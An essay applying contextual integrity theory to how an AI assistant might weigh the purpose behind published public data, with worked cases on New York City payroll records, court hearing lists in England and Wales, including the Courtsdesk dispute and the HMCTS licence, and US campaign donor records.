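# Using the purpose for which data was published to guide AI assistance

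## Contextual integrity and the purpose of published data

Public bodies publish a great deal of information about identifiable people. A city posts every employee's salary, a court lists the people due to appear before it, and an election regulator names campaign donors. These bodies usually have a reason for publishing, such as letting residents check how their city spends its money, but people can also use the records for other purposes. An AI assistant (a chatbot built on a language model, which can often search the web and run code) makes such uses far easier for someone with no skill in handling data. This raises the question of whether the original reason for publishing should make an assistant more willing to help with some requests and less willing to help with others.

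The most directly relevant theory of privacy is contextual integrity, developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of its social setting, so sharing a publicly available fact can still wrong the person it describes. However, the theory was not designed to address a publisher's reasons, and its proponents disagree about where purpose fits in it.

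### Privacy as appropriate flow

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) started from a puzzle about surveillance in public. Shopper cards and closed-circuit cameras record what people do in the open. Many people felt that something was wrong with this, but the leading accounts of privacy offered little basis for objecting. Nissenbaum took the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life divides into separate spheres, each with its own standards of justice, and applied it to information.

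The 2004 article worked with two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness fix what sort of information fits a setting: in the example that Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives, patients talk to their doctors about their bodies and not about their salaries. Norms of distribution govern where the information may go next. The later book, Nissenbaum (2010), *Privacy in Context*, argues for a right to the appropriate flow of information, as distinct from a right to control it or to keep others from it. In its developed form the theory describes each flow, meaning one transfer of information, by five parameters:

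- the subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality, consent or legal duty.

This description identifies people by their roles, such as patient, employer or voter. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) insists on specifying all five parameters, because an account that omits one is ambiguous. She gives the hypothetical example of the US Census Bureau giving its raw data to the immigration service. The subjects and the type of information would stay the same, but the change of recipient alone would breach the norm.

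The 2010 book turns this into a nine-step procedure, which Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) set out for researchers in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*. The evaluator describes a new practice as a flow, links it to a social context, identifies the actors and the transmission principle, and then looks for the established norms and any departures from them. A departure is initially presumed to be a violation, but this presumption can be overturned. Nissenbaum argues that if a departure settled the matter, the theory would block useful new practices and could not be used to criticise bad old ones.

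So there is a second stage, which begins with a presumption in favour of the established norm and then compares the old and new practices at three levels: the interests of the people affected, general ethical and political values, and, most distinctively, the ends of the particular context. Medical confidentiality, for example, protects patients from embarrassment and discrimination, but it also serves the ends of medicine, because patients who fear a leak may lie to their doctors or stay away. By the same reasoning, doctors may have to report an infectious disease to health officials even if the patient objects, since preventing contagion is one of the purposes of healthcare.

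A more recent version of the procedure, in Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, adds a useful distinction between flows that breach a norm and flows that fall into a lacuna, where no norm covers them. Both need the full evaluation, whereas the analysis stops if a flow conforms to the norms. Many requests to an AI assistant probably fall into a lacuna. People have some shared sense of who may look up a neighbour's salary, but much less of who may have a machine sort an entire city's payroll in a few seconds.

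The second stage does not rank the values it brings in, so two careful people can follow it faithfully and disagree. The presumption in favor of established norms can also be criticized. Nissenbaum defends it by arguing that these norms are a settled compromise between interests, but concedes that critics may call this naive, since practices often become established because they suit the powerful. The body that publishes public records is often the powerful party.

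### Why publication does not free data for every use

Putting public court records online changes who can receive them and on what conditions. Defenders of the practice say "public is public", meaning that nothing has changed because anyone could already read the records at the courthouse. Nissenbaum replies in the 2019 article by comparing the five parameters before and after. The subjects and the type of information are the same, but the recipient used to be someone interested enough to make the trip, and can now be anyone, including a data broker (a company that gathers and sells personal information). Recipients also no longer have to ask a clerk for one file at a time.

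Nissenbaum makes the same point about a shopping cart. Ten people who glance into it on ten different days are not equivalent to one company that records its contents every time. People can look back at a passer-by but not at whoever is watching through a street camera, so the camera removes a reciprocity that was part of the transmission principle, even if any passer-by could see what it sees. In her 2010 book, Nissenbaum concludes more generally that the distinction between public and private information, on which many privacy policies rest, obscures more than it clarifies.

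Inference raises a further problem, because analysts can derive sensitive facts from ordinary ones. The US retailer Target, for example, worked out from purchases which customers were pregnant. On the prevailing commercial view, anyone who lawfully holds the purchase records may use the result as they like. Nissenbaum disagrees. If there are strict norms about pregnancy, she thinks they still apply when someone infers a pregnancy from purchases of toiletries and vitamins, and there may even be a case for tightening the rules on the purchase data. Aggregation raises the same problem by combining separately published facts about a person into a record that no single source contained.

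Nissenbaum refutes the step from "anyone can get this" to "any use of it is acceptable". She does not show that any particular reuse of public data is wrong, because a breach of norms, or a gap in them, only starts an evaluation. The courthouse argument also loses much of its force where a legislature has deliberately put records online, because access by anyone, from anywhere, is then the established norm, and anyone who wants to restrict it is proposing a change.

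### Where purpose fits

Purpose is not one of the five parameters. A budget analyst and a loan broker may download the same file from the same page on the same terms, and the parameters would distinguish them only by their roles as recipients. Scholars have proposed three ways to incorporate purpose.

Nissenbaum treats purpose as part of the context. By 2019 she thought her earlier work had given this too little emphasis, and she wrote that goals, purposes and values "define the very essence" of a social context. Kumar and colleagues follow her by identifying the purpose along with the context, and only then asking whether the flow serves that purpose. They distinguish an activity (an insurer receives step counts from a workplace fitness scheme) from a purpose (the insurer uses them to offer discounts). They report that other researchers put purpose inside the transmission principle, and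 one group divides that principle into aims, conditions, modalities and consequences.

The remaining option is to add a sixth parameter for use. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has pressed for it because American privacy rules on health and financial information so often depend on how the information is used. Nissenbaum writes that she is "increasingly persuaded". She worries that a company can acquire data through a corporate takeover that it could not have obtained through an ordinary transfer. The matter was still open in May 2025, when *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025) described a research team considering whether its survey on generative AI should treat the purpose of sharing as a separate parameter. A small sign of the same unease appears in the glossary by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, which defines norms as specifying, among other things, "for what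 purposes" information may flow, but does not include purpose in its list of five parameters.

Whether purpose belongs to the transmission principle or to the context changes results. Suppose a city publishes salaries so that residents can watch its spending, and a lender uses them to find customers. If purpose is part of the transmission principle, the lender has breached the norm at the first comparison. If purpose belongs to the context, the lender's aim counts mainly in the later evaluation, where other considerations can outweigh it.

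The reason a publisher gives for releasing data also differs from the ends of the context. Accountable government, for example, is a much wider aim than any statement of purpose that a publisher writes on its data portal. At a 2026 symposium on contextual integrity, the computer scientist Noah Apthorpe pointed to organisations that define their purposes so as to justify collecting more data than people would expect (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026, *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report*). He also described "context gaming", in which an organisation shapes people's expectations until a doubtful flow seems normal. A public body that disliked scrutiny could instead declare a narrow purpose and then call every critical use a misuse.

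### Purpose, licence, law and the user's aim

A real data set helps to distinguish several things that arguments about reuse tend to conflate. NYC Open Data's *Citywide Payroll Data (Fiscal Year)* covers New York City's municipal workforce. Each record lists an employee's name, agency, job title, start date, work borough, leave status, base salary, regular and overtime hours, and the amounts paid.

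The purpose of collection is the reason the city has these records. Agencies enter them into a personnel system, and the city would need most of them to employ and pay people even if it published nothing. The city publishes them for a different purpose. The portal's description refers to "public interest in how the City's budget is being spent" on salaries and overtime, but gives this as the reason the data "is collected", which shows how easily even a publisher can confuse the two purposes.

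A licence is the set of conditions that a publisher attaches to the reuse of its data, and open-data licences usually attach very few. In this case a statute has largely settled the terms. New York City's open data law requires agencies to offer public data sets "without any restrictions on their use", though the city may require a third party that passes the data on to name the source and version and to describe any changes. The city therefore could not turn its interest in budget oversight into a binding condition. It also didn't need a special reason to publish the payroll, because a local law of 2012 required the city to put all its "public" data on a single portal by the end of 2018, according to NYC Open Data's *Laws and Reports*.

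Other laws, such as those on harassment or lending, still bind the person who uses the file. That person also has their own aim, which an assistant can learn only from the conversation. So the same row of data may exist to pay someone, be online to inform taxpayers, be legally free for any use, and be used by someone with a different aim.

European data protection law gives purpose legal force. Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in ways incompatible with them (quoted in Carter Center, 2016). Further processing for public-interest archiving, research or statistics does not count as incompatible if it meets the safeguards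 of Article 89(1).

Compatible does not mean identical. Article 6(4) gives a test for cases where neither consent nor certain kinds of law already cover the new purpose. The organisation must take into account, among other things:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context of collection, and especially the relationship between the people concerned and the organisation;
- the nature of the data, with more caution for sensitive kinds such as health or criminal records;
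- the possible consequences for the people concerned;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

Helbing, in *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, stresses that Article 6(4) sets a test of compatibility and is not itself a legal ground for processing. Its list of factors has much in common with contextual integrity, since it covers relationships and kinds of information and leaves the weighing to judgement.

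These rules bind data controllers, the people or bodies that decide why and how to process personal data. The GDPR normally does not apply to a New Yorker who searches New York's payroll, and even in Europe it exempts purely personal or household activity, which would often cover a private person looking up a relative. The company behind an AI assistant is a controller for some of its own processing and has to comply, but complying does not settle whether the assistant should help with a lawful request.

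Purpose limitation also restricts the reuse of published data less than one might expect. The United Kingdom's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* now defines the "original purpose", in Article 8A, as the one for which "the controller collected the data". On a literal reading, a lender that copies a payroll file has collected it for lending from the start, so there is no change of purpose to test. The lender would still need a lawful ground, but the compatibility test would no longer take account of the city's reason for publishing. According to Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, the legal researcher Bilgesu Sumer called the GDPR insufficient and "almost inapplicable" for a related practice, the mass gathering of public personal data to train AI models.

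### Four positions

If the law does not decide the matter, an assistant (or the company that writes its rules) needs its own view of how much weight to give the purpose for which data was published. There are four main views.

One view is that purpose is irrelevant. On this view, the legislature decided that the data should be open, people may use it as they please, and an assistant should refuse only when a request is illegal or likely to do harm, as it would with any other information. New York's statute fits this view well. Another point in its favour is that much of the value of open data comes from uses the publisher never thought of. But a rule that stops a city from imposing restrictions does not require anybody else to assist. It is also hard to judge whether a request is likely to do harm without any idea of what the people in the records had reason to expect.

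That last difficulty is a reason to treat purpose as evidence, with no authority of its own. It helps the assistant infer expectations about the data's use and which risks the publisher probably weighed before releasing it. Somebody has presumably thought about uses close to the stated purpose, while distant uses may carry risks that nobody considered. This inference can be wrong in either direction, and better evidence about the actual harm should override it.

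The other two positions give purpose some weight of its own. Under the licensing use of purpose (unrelated to copyright licences), the reason data was published is a reason to help with a request that might otherwise look doubtful. For example, asking how much a named stranger earned last year seems like prying, but it seems like a legitimate civic question if the stranger is a public employee whose salary was published so that people can check public pay. Under the restricting use, a mismatch between the request and the publication purpose is a reason to limit help or refuse it. This is the closest of the four positions to purpose limitation in the GDPR. Somebody can hold both positions, or accept the licensing use and reject the restricting one.

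Ordinary requests rarely show the difference between these views, because uses that fit the purpose of publication tend to be harmless and harmful uses tend not to fit it. The difference shows when a harmless use does not fit the purpose, or a harmful one does. A historian who counts surnames in the payroll to study immigration is using it in a way the city did not have in mind, but is hurting no one. Under the restricting use, the mismatch is still a reason against helping, while under the evidence view there is almost no such reason once it is clear that the work is harmless. A campaigner who posts one junior clerk's overtime to an angry audience is, in a sense, overseeing spending, so the licensing use favours helping, but the clerk may well receive threats. Anyone who gives purpose weight of its own has to say how much, and what outweighs it.

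### Three requests to a payroll portal

Suppose three people bring New York's payroll file to an assistant. One wants to compare overtime by department, one wants to know what a named former spouse earns, and one wants a list of low-paid staff to sell loans to. The five parameters for each request are as follows.

| | The city's publication | Overtime by department | A former spouse's pay | Leads for loans |
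|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | City employees | Departments, with employees only inside the totals | One named person | Many named people, picked for low pay |
| Sender | The city, through its portal | The portal, by way of the assistant | The portal, by way of the assistant | The portal, by way of the assistant |
| Recipient | The public, as taxpayers and voters | A resident, reporter or researcher | A former spouse | A lender |
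| Type of information | Names, jobs, hours and pay | Overtime totals | One salary, with agency and borough in the same row | Pay, read as a sign of needing credit |
| Transmission principle | Open publication under statute | Unchanged | Unchanged in form | Unchanged in form |

The row for the sender is simpler than reality. According to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, participants at the 2026 symposium worried that AI agents (language models that can search, run tools and take several steps towards a task) make it less clear who sends information, who receives it and who is responsible for it. The company that runs the assistant may also keep a copy of any information that passes through it.

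The overtime request is easy, and all four positions agree on it. NYC Open Data lists this analysis as a use for the file, so the flow conforms and needs no further evaluation. The publisher's notes still help improve the answer. The city changed how it counts overtime hours starting in fiscal year 2023 and warns readers not to compare hours from before and after the change, though comparisons in dollars remain sound. An assistant that takes the purpose seriously would tell the user this.

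The former spouse's request is harder to judge. The city chose to publish names when it could have published totals, so searching for one person is an ordinary use of the file. It also redacted data from the police department and the district attorneys' offices, partly because disclosure could endanger the people listed. The city therefore considered the dangers of naming at least some of its staff and still left the other names in, which is fair evidence that it regarded a salary lookup as tolerable. But the recipient here is a former partner rather than a taxpayer, and that changes the risks. A salary figure by itself does limited damage, and people have ordinary reasons to want one, such as working out child support. The agency and work borough in the same row are riskier, because they could help someone find a person who has left them. On the evidence view, a sensible answer might give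 the pay, leave out the workplace, and look for signs in the conversation that the user is pursuing the other person.

Using the purpose of publication to restrict help works badly here because it penalises candour. The assistant refuses a user who mentions the divorce but gives the same pay figure to one who types only the name, since that request looks like any other check on public pay.

The loan list changes almost everything except the formal terms of access. The lender selects people for their low pay and takes that pay as a sign that they need credit, which is the kind of inference Nissenbaum warns about. The inference is also poor, because a low figure may belong to someone who works part-time or joined late in the year. The payroll holds no home addresses or telephone numbers, so the lender would have to combine it with another source. The employees cannot opt out. The list does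 not serve the context's purpose, oversight of spending, and could harm it if sales calls led city workers to demand that their names come off the portal. That argument resembles the one about patients who stop confiding in doctors, although here it is speculation.

Most people would expect an assistant to be wary of this request, and three of the four positions can explain why. Under the restricting use, the reason is the mismatch itself, and on the evidence view it is what the mismatch suggests about risk. Someone who thinks purpose irrelevant can point to the harm that expensive loans do to people with little money. The licensing use gives no reason for wariness, because it implies only that the purpose doesn't support the request. The positions differ again if the lender is a non-profit credit union that wants to offer city workers a cheap way out of high-interest debt. That plan fits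 the publication purpose no better than the payday lender's does, so the restricting use counts equally against both.

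## Court hearing lists in England and Wales: bulk analysis by licence

Like New York City's payroll file, court records in England and Wales name people who would rather stay out of view. New York's open data law stops the city from attaching conditions to its file, but HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the government agency that runs the courts of England and Wales, sets conditions on reuse. For years these conditions mostly concerned who wanted the fuller data and why. Since July 2026, HMCTS has also run a licensing scheme based on whether a machine will process the records in bulk.

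A hearing list is a court's timetable for the day. Magistrates' courts, where almost all criminal cases begin, first put theirs online in September 2020. According to the Magistrates' Association, the online lists carry the same details as those displayed in court buildings: the defendant's full name, who is prosecuting, the courtroom, the time and the case number. Journalists can get more, including the charges, the outcome and the sentence, but under HMCTS's *Protocol on sharing court lists, registers and documents with the media* (2023), they may not pass the information outside the media and its lawyers "for reasons unconnected with journalism". Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, defended this extra access in the House of Lords on 11 February 2026, on the grounds that journalists know the rules on contempt of court and that the protocol makes clear how they can use the data (Hansard,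 2026).

### The Courtsdesk dispute

In 2020 Courtsdesk, a company founded by former newspaper editor Enda Leahy, agreed with HMCTS to run a pilot that would make the data journalists already received searchable. HMCTS's *Pilot arrangements for sharing magistrates courts information* describes the aim as learning how lists and registers (the courts' records of results) could supply a national digital news feed. A revised version, HMCTS's *Amended Courtsdesk Arrangement* (2021), limited use of the data to services for "the accredited news media", and the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, approved that purpose.

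More than 1,500 journalists at 39 media organisations came to use the service. They could follow a case from one hearing to the next and see any reporting restrictions, which courts often fail to repeat in later entries. This let them find problems that a reporter sitting in one courtroom could hardly have found. In *What are they trying to hide?*, Parsonson (2026) gives the example of *The Times* using notes of court appearances to show that violent criminals had gone months without the electronic tags they were supposed to wear.

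The data also showed how badly the courts publicised their own work. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Case* (Leahy, 2026), Courtsdesk's founder counts 1.6 million cases that courts heard without any advance notice to the press. He also told *The Times* that the court service's own records were accurate only 4.2% of the time, a figure that Legal Cheek's *Ministry of Justice orders deletion of the UK’s largest court reporting database* (2026) repeats. MPs took this up in the Commons debate of 10 February (Hansard, 2026). Katie Lam, a Conservative, took it to mean that 24 of every 25 listed cases were wrong. Jess Brown-Fuller, a Liberal Democrat, attributed a rounded version of the figure to HMCTS. Neither explained what made a listing accurate, and the figure would be much less serious if a hearing that started in the courtroom next door counted as an error. The 1.6 million hearings without notice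 are better evidence of a failure of open justice, though that count is also Courtsdesk's own.

According to Leahy, Courtsdesk sent HMCTS its report on what it had learned from the pilot in September 2024, and in July 2025 Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, approved a formal agreement to continue. HMCTS began drafting a licence, asked the company for technical and data protection documents, and raised a concern about a test feature that used AI. Leahy says that on 19 November HMCTS told Courtsdesk that the data would stop and that the company had to delete everything it held.

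The first deadline was 19 December. Courtsdesk sent the formal letter that precedes a judicial review, in which a court examines whether a government decision was lawful, and the government moved the deadline to 9 February 2026. The Commons debate followed on 10 February and the Lords debate on 11 February. Andy Slaughter, chair of the Commons Justice Committee, also wrote to Sackman asking whether the data would move to the government's promised replacement. In his letter, the Justice Committee's *Courtsdesk* (2026), he noted that the ministry had judged the pilot a success.

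On 18 February Leahy gave up and announced that Courtsdesk would delete 4.8 million records the next day, since a judicial review could have cost as much as £150,000, plus the government's costs if the company lost. That evening the government's lawyers asked him to wait. HMCTS published a notice inviting views on a new licence, and the ministry began exploring how Courtsdesk could restart its service under data protection rules, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Open Justice*. The archive survived, but in the September 2026 issue of the *British Journalism Review* Parsonson described journalists as still locked out.

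### What Courtsdesk did wrong, if anything

Sackman told the Commons that Courtsdesk had shared private and legally sensitive information with an AI company, in direct breach of its agreement. She said the information covered at least 700 cases and potentially included the addresses and dates of birth of defendants and victims. On 27 February, in the written answer *Law Reporting* (Sackman, 2026), she dropped the word "potentially" and stated that the data included people's full names, addresses and dates of birth. In another answer that day, she said Courtsdesk had also breached its agreement to hold court data for no more than six months by building a historical database.

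Leahy denies that Courtsdesk broke the agreement or ever admitted doing so. In The Journal's *UK's Ministry of Justice orders deletion of court reporting database*, he says Courtsdesk did not "share" anything with the AI company but "hired them to test an idea". According to Parsonson, the idea was to remove unnecessary details about victims from the records. The contract barred the AI company from using the data for anything else, passing it on or training a model with it. The test ran in an encrypted environment that wiped itself every 24 hours. Courtsdesk had written to the government 16 times without getting a substantive reply.

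Lord Keen, a Conservative lawyer, made a more technical defence in the Lords. Under Article 4(10) of the GDPR, a firm that processes data on another's behalf is not a "third party". That reading of the definition is correct, but it does little to help Courtsdesk. The promise the minister relied on, as set out in Sackman (2026), in *Courtsdesk*, was not to pass data to anyone except journalists without permission, and a contractor is not a journalist. Keen also called the AI firm's work "sub-processing". If Courtsdesk was itself only a processor for HMCTS, Article 28 of the GDPR required it to get authorisation before bringing in another processor.

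The ministers' case had weaknesses too. The ministry's own data protection officials concluded that the incident was not serious enough to refer to the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator, and Sackman accepted their advice but asked them to look again. The Journal wrongly reported this as the regulator's own view. Leahy also points to a contradiction. The November 2025 notice accused Courtsdesk of breaching the agreement, but when the company threatened to go to court, government lawyers argued that the pilot had expired and that no contract or licence existed. Levitt, meanwhile, told the Lords that there was a licensing agreement and that Courtsdesk had clearly breached it.

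Contextual integrity helps to separate the question of who received the data from the question of purpose. The AI company was a new recipient, and Courtsdesk had received the data on condition that it not share it with new recipients without HMCTS's agreement. But the purpose seems to have stayed the same. If the test was meant to remove victims' details from a service for reporters, it served the news media, as the Lord Chancellor had approved, as well as the minister's declared concern for victims, and a rule about purpose alone would have permitted it. HMCTS still had good reason to restrict recipients because, as Levitt complained, officials had never seen the AI company's contract and could not know what the company would do with people's addresses.

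The six-month limit is more awkward for Courtsdesk. Leahy describes an archive that reaches back to 2020, and his main answer is that HMCTS wrote dozens of times after the pilot expired to approve its continuation. Six months is long enough for lists meant to tell people when to turn up at court, but far too short for finding out whether courts have neglected something for years, as *The Times* did with the tags. The limit therefore implied a narrower purpose than open justice, the principle both sides invoked.

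### The licence of July 2026

HMCTS published its new terms on 15 July 2026. According to HMCTS (2026), it designed the Third-Party Courts and Tribunals Data Licence jointly with the Ministry of Justice, the National Archives and the judiciary. Licensees receive raw data from the Court and Tribunal Hearings Service (CaTH), an online portal that anyone can read without registering. Since April 2026 the portal has carried every criminal hearing list as well as the civil, family and tribunal lists.

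In its guidance for applicants, HMCTS (2026) says it publishes the lists to fulfil certain legal obligations, uphold the principle of open justice, and aid the administration of justice. This statement of purpose is explicit, but it helps an assistant less than it might expect. "Certain legal obligations" is too vague to include or exclude any particular use. Open justice covers a reporter checking a sentence and perhaps also a neighbour who wants to know what the man next door has done. The administration of justice is narrower, since it mostly means getting the right people to the right courtroom.

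HMCTS gives separate aims for the licensing scheme, including innovation in legal technology, less unmet legal demand and economic growth. These are reasons for letting companies use the lists once they exist, not for naming defendants on a public list. HMCTS has therefore approved purposes beyond its three original reasons for publishing, so someone who treated those reasons as the limit of acceptable use would be stricter than HMCTS is.

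Anyone who wants to perform "computational analysis" of CaTH data, whether for research and development or to help provide a product or service, must apply for a licence. HMCTS defines the term as processing data "in bulk and at a scale that requires a machine". The definition includes:

- analysing information that is not in machine-readable form;
- scanning and searching published information by program;
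- using algorithms to conduct analysis.

It leaves out manual processing by a person, even when that person goes through a large number of records.

Applicants complete a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks to the people in the data, and check that their systems can connect to CaTH. The application then goes to a panel chaired by a member of the judiciary. In a letter of 15 July, available as the Justice Committee's *Correspondence from Sarah Sackman KC MP, Minister for Courts and Legal Services* (2026), Sackman explained that applicants have to show that their use is lawful and consistent with open justice, judicial independence, data protection rules, "anti-bias, and computer-generated transparency". Licences are free, and HMCTS can grant many of them. Some applicants the panel refuses can appeal.

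There are two kinds of licence, according to the Law Gazette, which quotes HMCTS's fuller guidance. An experimental licence lasts one year and lets a developer build a proof of concept but not release it to customers or the public. A transactional licence lasts three years and permits commercial products. HMCTS offers only the experimental kind for work it considers high-risk, which includes:

- producing fully automated legal advice;
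- predicting legal decisions directly for a client or consumer;
- otherwise directly influencing somebody's decision about whether to take legal action;
- profiling individuals, such as judges.

This list fits poorly with the scheme's own aims. Many people never pursue a good claim because they cannot afford a lawyer to assess it, and this is a large part of what "unmet legal demand" means. Software that roughly estimated their chances would help, but HMCTS keeps such software off the market until a developer persuades it otherwise. There is a case for caution, because a tool trained on incomplete lists may lead someone to drop a claim they would have won. But the restriction comes from worry about a particular harm and does not follow from any of the three reasons for publishing.

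A summary of Sackman's letter mentions limits on how long licensees may keep data, and bans on letting search engines index it and on "LLM sharing" (sharing with large language models), a phrase the summary does not define. The ban might only stop licensees from handing over the lists as training data, or it might also stop them from sending a single list to a commercial model for processing. On the wider reading, a company that repeated Courtsdesk's redaction test with an outside model would break the rules again, however careful its contract.

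### The Open Justice Licence

The National Archives, which publishes court judgments through Find Case Law, sets almost the same limit. The stated purpose of its *Open Justice Licence v2.0* is to support open justice. The licence lets people copy, share and sell the material, including as part of a commercial product, as long as they name the source, respect the dignity of the courts and do not jeopardise the administration of justice. It does not cover computational analysis, which under its terms includes indexing by search engines. The National Archives' *When you need permission* gives examples of free use, including reading judgments, using the search box and downloading cases one at a time. Text mining, statistics across the whole collection and training an AI model all need a separate licence, which is also free.

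A publisher could therefore sell a book of judgments about named people without asking permission, while a doctoral student who wanted to count how often judges cite a statute would first have to answer 29 questions. Whether the use is commercial makes no difference. The National Archives says it treats the two uses differently to protect personal data and the administration of justice.

Some of the 29 questions are about purpose. Under The National Archives' *What you need to apply for a licence*, applicants describe what they want to achieve, whom they will serve, and whether the analysis will focus on specific individuals. They also accept, as licence terms, nine principles that the Ministry of Justice drew up in 2023. The principle on "discoverability" distinguishes publicly available information from readily available information. Nissenbaum made much the same point about court records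 moving from the courthouse to the internet.

Version 2.0 also covers hearing lists and registers where the National Archives has authorised their use on these terms. It allows people to keep hearings data for up to two years, four times Courtsdesk's limit. The difference is hard to explain by purpose, since open justice is the declared aim in both cases.

The legal basis of the Open Justice Licence may partly explain why it focuses on the scale of use. The licence grants permission under copyright and database right, but does not give anyone a lawful ground for processing personal data. Database right protects the effort of compiling a collection, and a person infringes it by taking a substantial part, or by taking small parts repeatedly and systematically. A publisher that relies on this right can therefore control bulk use more easily than other uses. The Law Gazette reports that, for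 restricted details such as the names of parties, HMCTS relies instead on the Lord Chancellor's inherent powers.

### Limits on purpose and limits on scale

The media protocol limits the purpose for which data can be used. The definition of computational analysis sets a limit on scale, meaning how much users process and by what means, and the panel considers purpose only when it assesses an application. HMCTS has therefore become stricter about method but more relaxed about purpose, since a legal technology company with no interest in journalism can now apply for data.

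A limit on scale and a limit on purpose can easily restrict different uses. Suppose a firm pays thirty people to read every list in the country each morning and type out the names of defendants, so that employers can avoid hiring them. HMCTS exempts this work from the licence because it is manual, whatever the number of records. (Data protection law would still apply to the firm, and is stricter about criminal allegations than about most other information.) A charity that writes a short program to measure how long rape cases wait for trial would need a licence, even though its work is close to the main purpose of open justice.

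Courtsdesk's count of 1.6 million unannounced hearings is another example, because nobody could have produced it by hand. A company that wants to repeat that work with CaTH data now needs approval under a scheme run by HMCTS, whose performance it would be measuring. There is no good evidence that HMCTS shut Courtsdesk down to avoid embarrassment. Sackman approved a new agreement in July 2025, ten months after the company had delivered its report, which makes that motive less likely. But a later minister might be less tolerant of criticism, and the phrase "consistent with open justice principles" gives a panel wide discretion. Having a judge chair the panel offers some protection, though less when the research is about judges.

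Even so, scale is a reasonable thing to regulate. Much of the harm from court lists comes from aggregation, and doing that by hand would mean hiring the thirty readers. They would cost so much that the firm would probably never hire them, so the exemption for manual work may be less of a loophole than it looks. Paper records gave people the same sort of protection, which lawyers call practical obscurity. Scale is also easier to check than purpose. An applicant can describe a blacklist as "risk research", but downloading every list in England leaves a record in the server log.

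### One hearing or every list

The exemption for a person working by hand does not clearly cover an AI assistant, because an assistant is always a machine. Suppose a user asks when her brother is due at Leeds Magistrates' Court on Thursday, and the assistant opens one page and gives her the time. She could have done this herself, it is not bulk processing, and the lists exist partly to get people to the right court at the right time. Purpose and scale both favour helping, and mentioning licences would be silly.

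If she knows only that the hearing is "somewhere in Yorkshire, this month", the assistant may have to open a hundred lists to find one line. Parsonson complains that outsiders cannot search criminal cases by a defendant's name, so there may be no quicker way. The user's aim is still innocent, but the method now looks like the "programmatic scanning and searching" in HMCTS's definition. A sensible reading would be based on the result, which is one fact for one person, with no database kept. On a literal reading, it is less clear that the assistant may do this, particularly as the company behind it is providing a service.

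Suppose a tenant-screening firm, which checks applicants for landlords, asks an assistant to scan every list each morning, save the names and flag any that match people looking for a flat. This is computational analysis on any reading, so the firm needs a licence. It would struggle to get a useful one, since profiling individuals is high-risk and an experimental licence would not let it release the results to landlords. The assistant should therefore ask whether the firm holds a licence that covers the work before writing any code.

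Considering why the lists are published still catches problems that the licence check misses. A hearing list shows that the state has accused someone, and some of those people will be acquitted. A basic magistrates' list gives a name without a date of birth or an address, so a landlord could easily turn away the wrong John Smith. The lists are published so that the public can watch the courts, and they are little help in judging who would make a good tenant. They cause the same trouble when a landlord pastes in a single list and asks whether one applicant appears on it, though that request is far too small to count as bulk analysis. An assistant that had learned only the rule on scale would answer without considering these problems.

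The rule on scale also does not specify whether to count one user's requests or all users' requests together. Thousands of landlords could each ask the same assistant about one name, and each request would look like the sister's. Together, the requests would amount to the screening service that HMCTS would probably not license, run by the assistant's company instead of the firm. No single conversation would reveal this, but the company could find out by checking its usage records.

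## US campaign donor records: disclosure with forbidden uses

HMCTS makes companies apply before they process court lists in bulk. US election law, by contrast, lets anyone download campaign donor records at any scale without a licence, but Congress has banned two kinds of use.

The Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 requires political committees (candidates' campaigns, parties and other groups that raise money for federal elections) to report the name, mailing address, occupation and employer of each person who gives them more than $200 in a year or election cycle. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has to publish each report within 48 hours. Online platforms that pass donations on to candidates, such as ActBlue and WinRed, have to report every donation, so someone who gives a candidate one dollar through ActBlue may have their home address published on a government website.

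In Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the Supreme Court named three aims that justify this publicity, which the FEC's *Modification and Redaction of Contributor Information* (2024) restates:

- telling voters who pays for a candidate or committee;
- deterring corruption and the appearance of it;
- stopping people from getting round the limits on contributions.

### Two forbidden uses

Under 52 U.S.C. 30111(a)(4), nobody may sell or use information copied from the reports "for the purpose of soliciting contributions or for commercial purposes". According to the FEC's *Sale or use of contributor information* (2018), the ban on soliciting covers charitable as well as political contributions. The restriction protects only individual donors, so anyone may compile and sell the names of political committees.

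Senator Henry Bellmon of Oklahoma proposed the ban in 1971. His state was selling the names of new car buyers to list brokers, and he feared that selling donors' names the same way would discourage people from donating. The bill's sponsor accepted the amendment but doubted it would work, because some people were bound to use any available list. In response to another senator's question, Bellmon confirmed that the only purpose was to stop commercial use and agreed that newspapers could still print lists of donors.

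The FEC later wrote a media exception into its regulations. Newspapers, magazines, books and "other similar communications" may use donor information as long as their principal purpose is not to pass it on for soliciting contributions or other commercial ends.

To help catch people who break the rule, Congress also lets committees add up to ten invented donors to each report, a practice known as salting. The committee credits them with part of its small donations and gives each a real address, such as an employee's. It sends the FEC a separate list of the fakes, which stays off the public record. If an appeal for money arrives for one of them, the committee knows that somebody has copied its report. Salting only catches people who write to the invented donors. Because of salting, an assistant listing a committee's donors may name a few fictitious ones.

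### What counts as commercial

Newspapers are commercial products, so a literal ban on commercial use would stop them from reporting on donors. Two courts looked to Congress's intent for a narrower meaning and reached opposite results.

Political Contributions Data (PCD), a New York company, sold printed reports compiled from FEC records. One covered donations by senior staff at the 700 largest US corporations, and another listed donors of $500 or more in each congressional district. The reports left out addresses and telephone numbers, and every page carried a warning against using them for solicitation or commercial purposes. By June 1987 PCD had sold about 100 reports and billed $9,398.76. The National Republican Congressional Committee complained, the FEC sued, and a trial judge fined the company $5,000.

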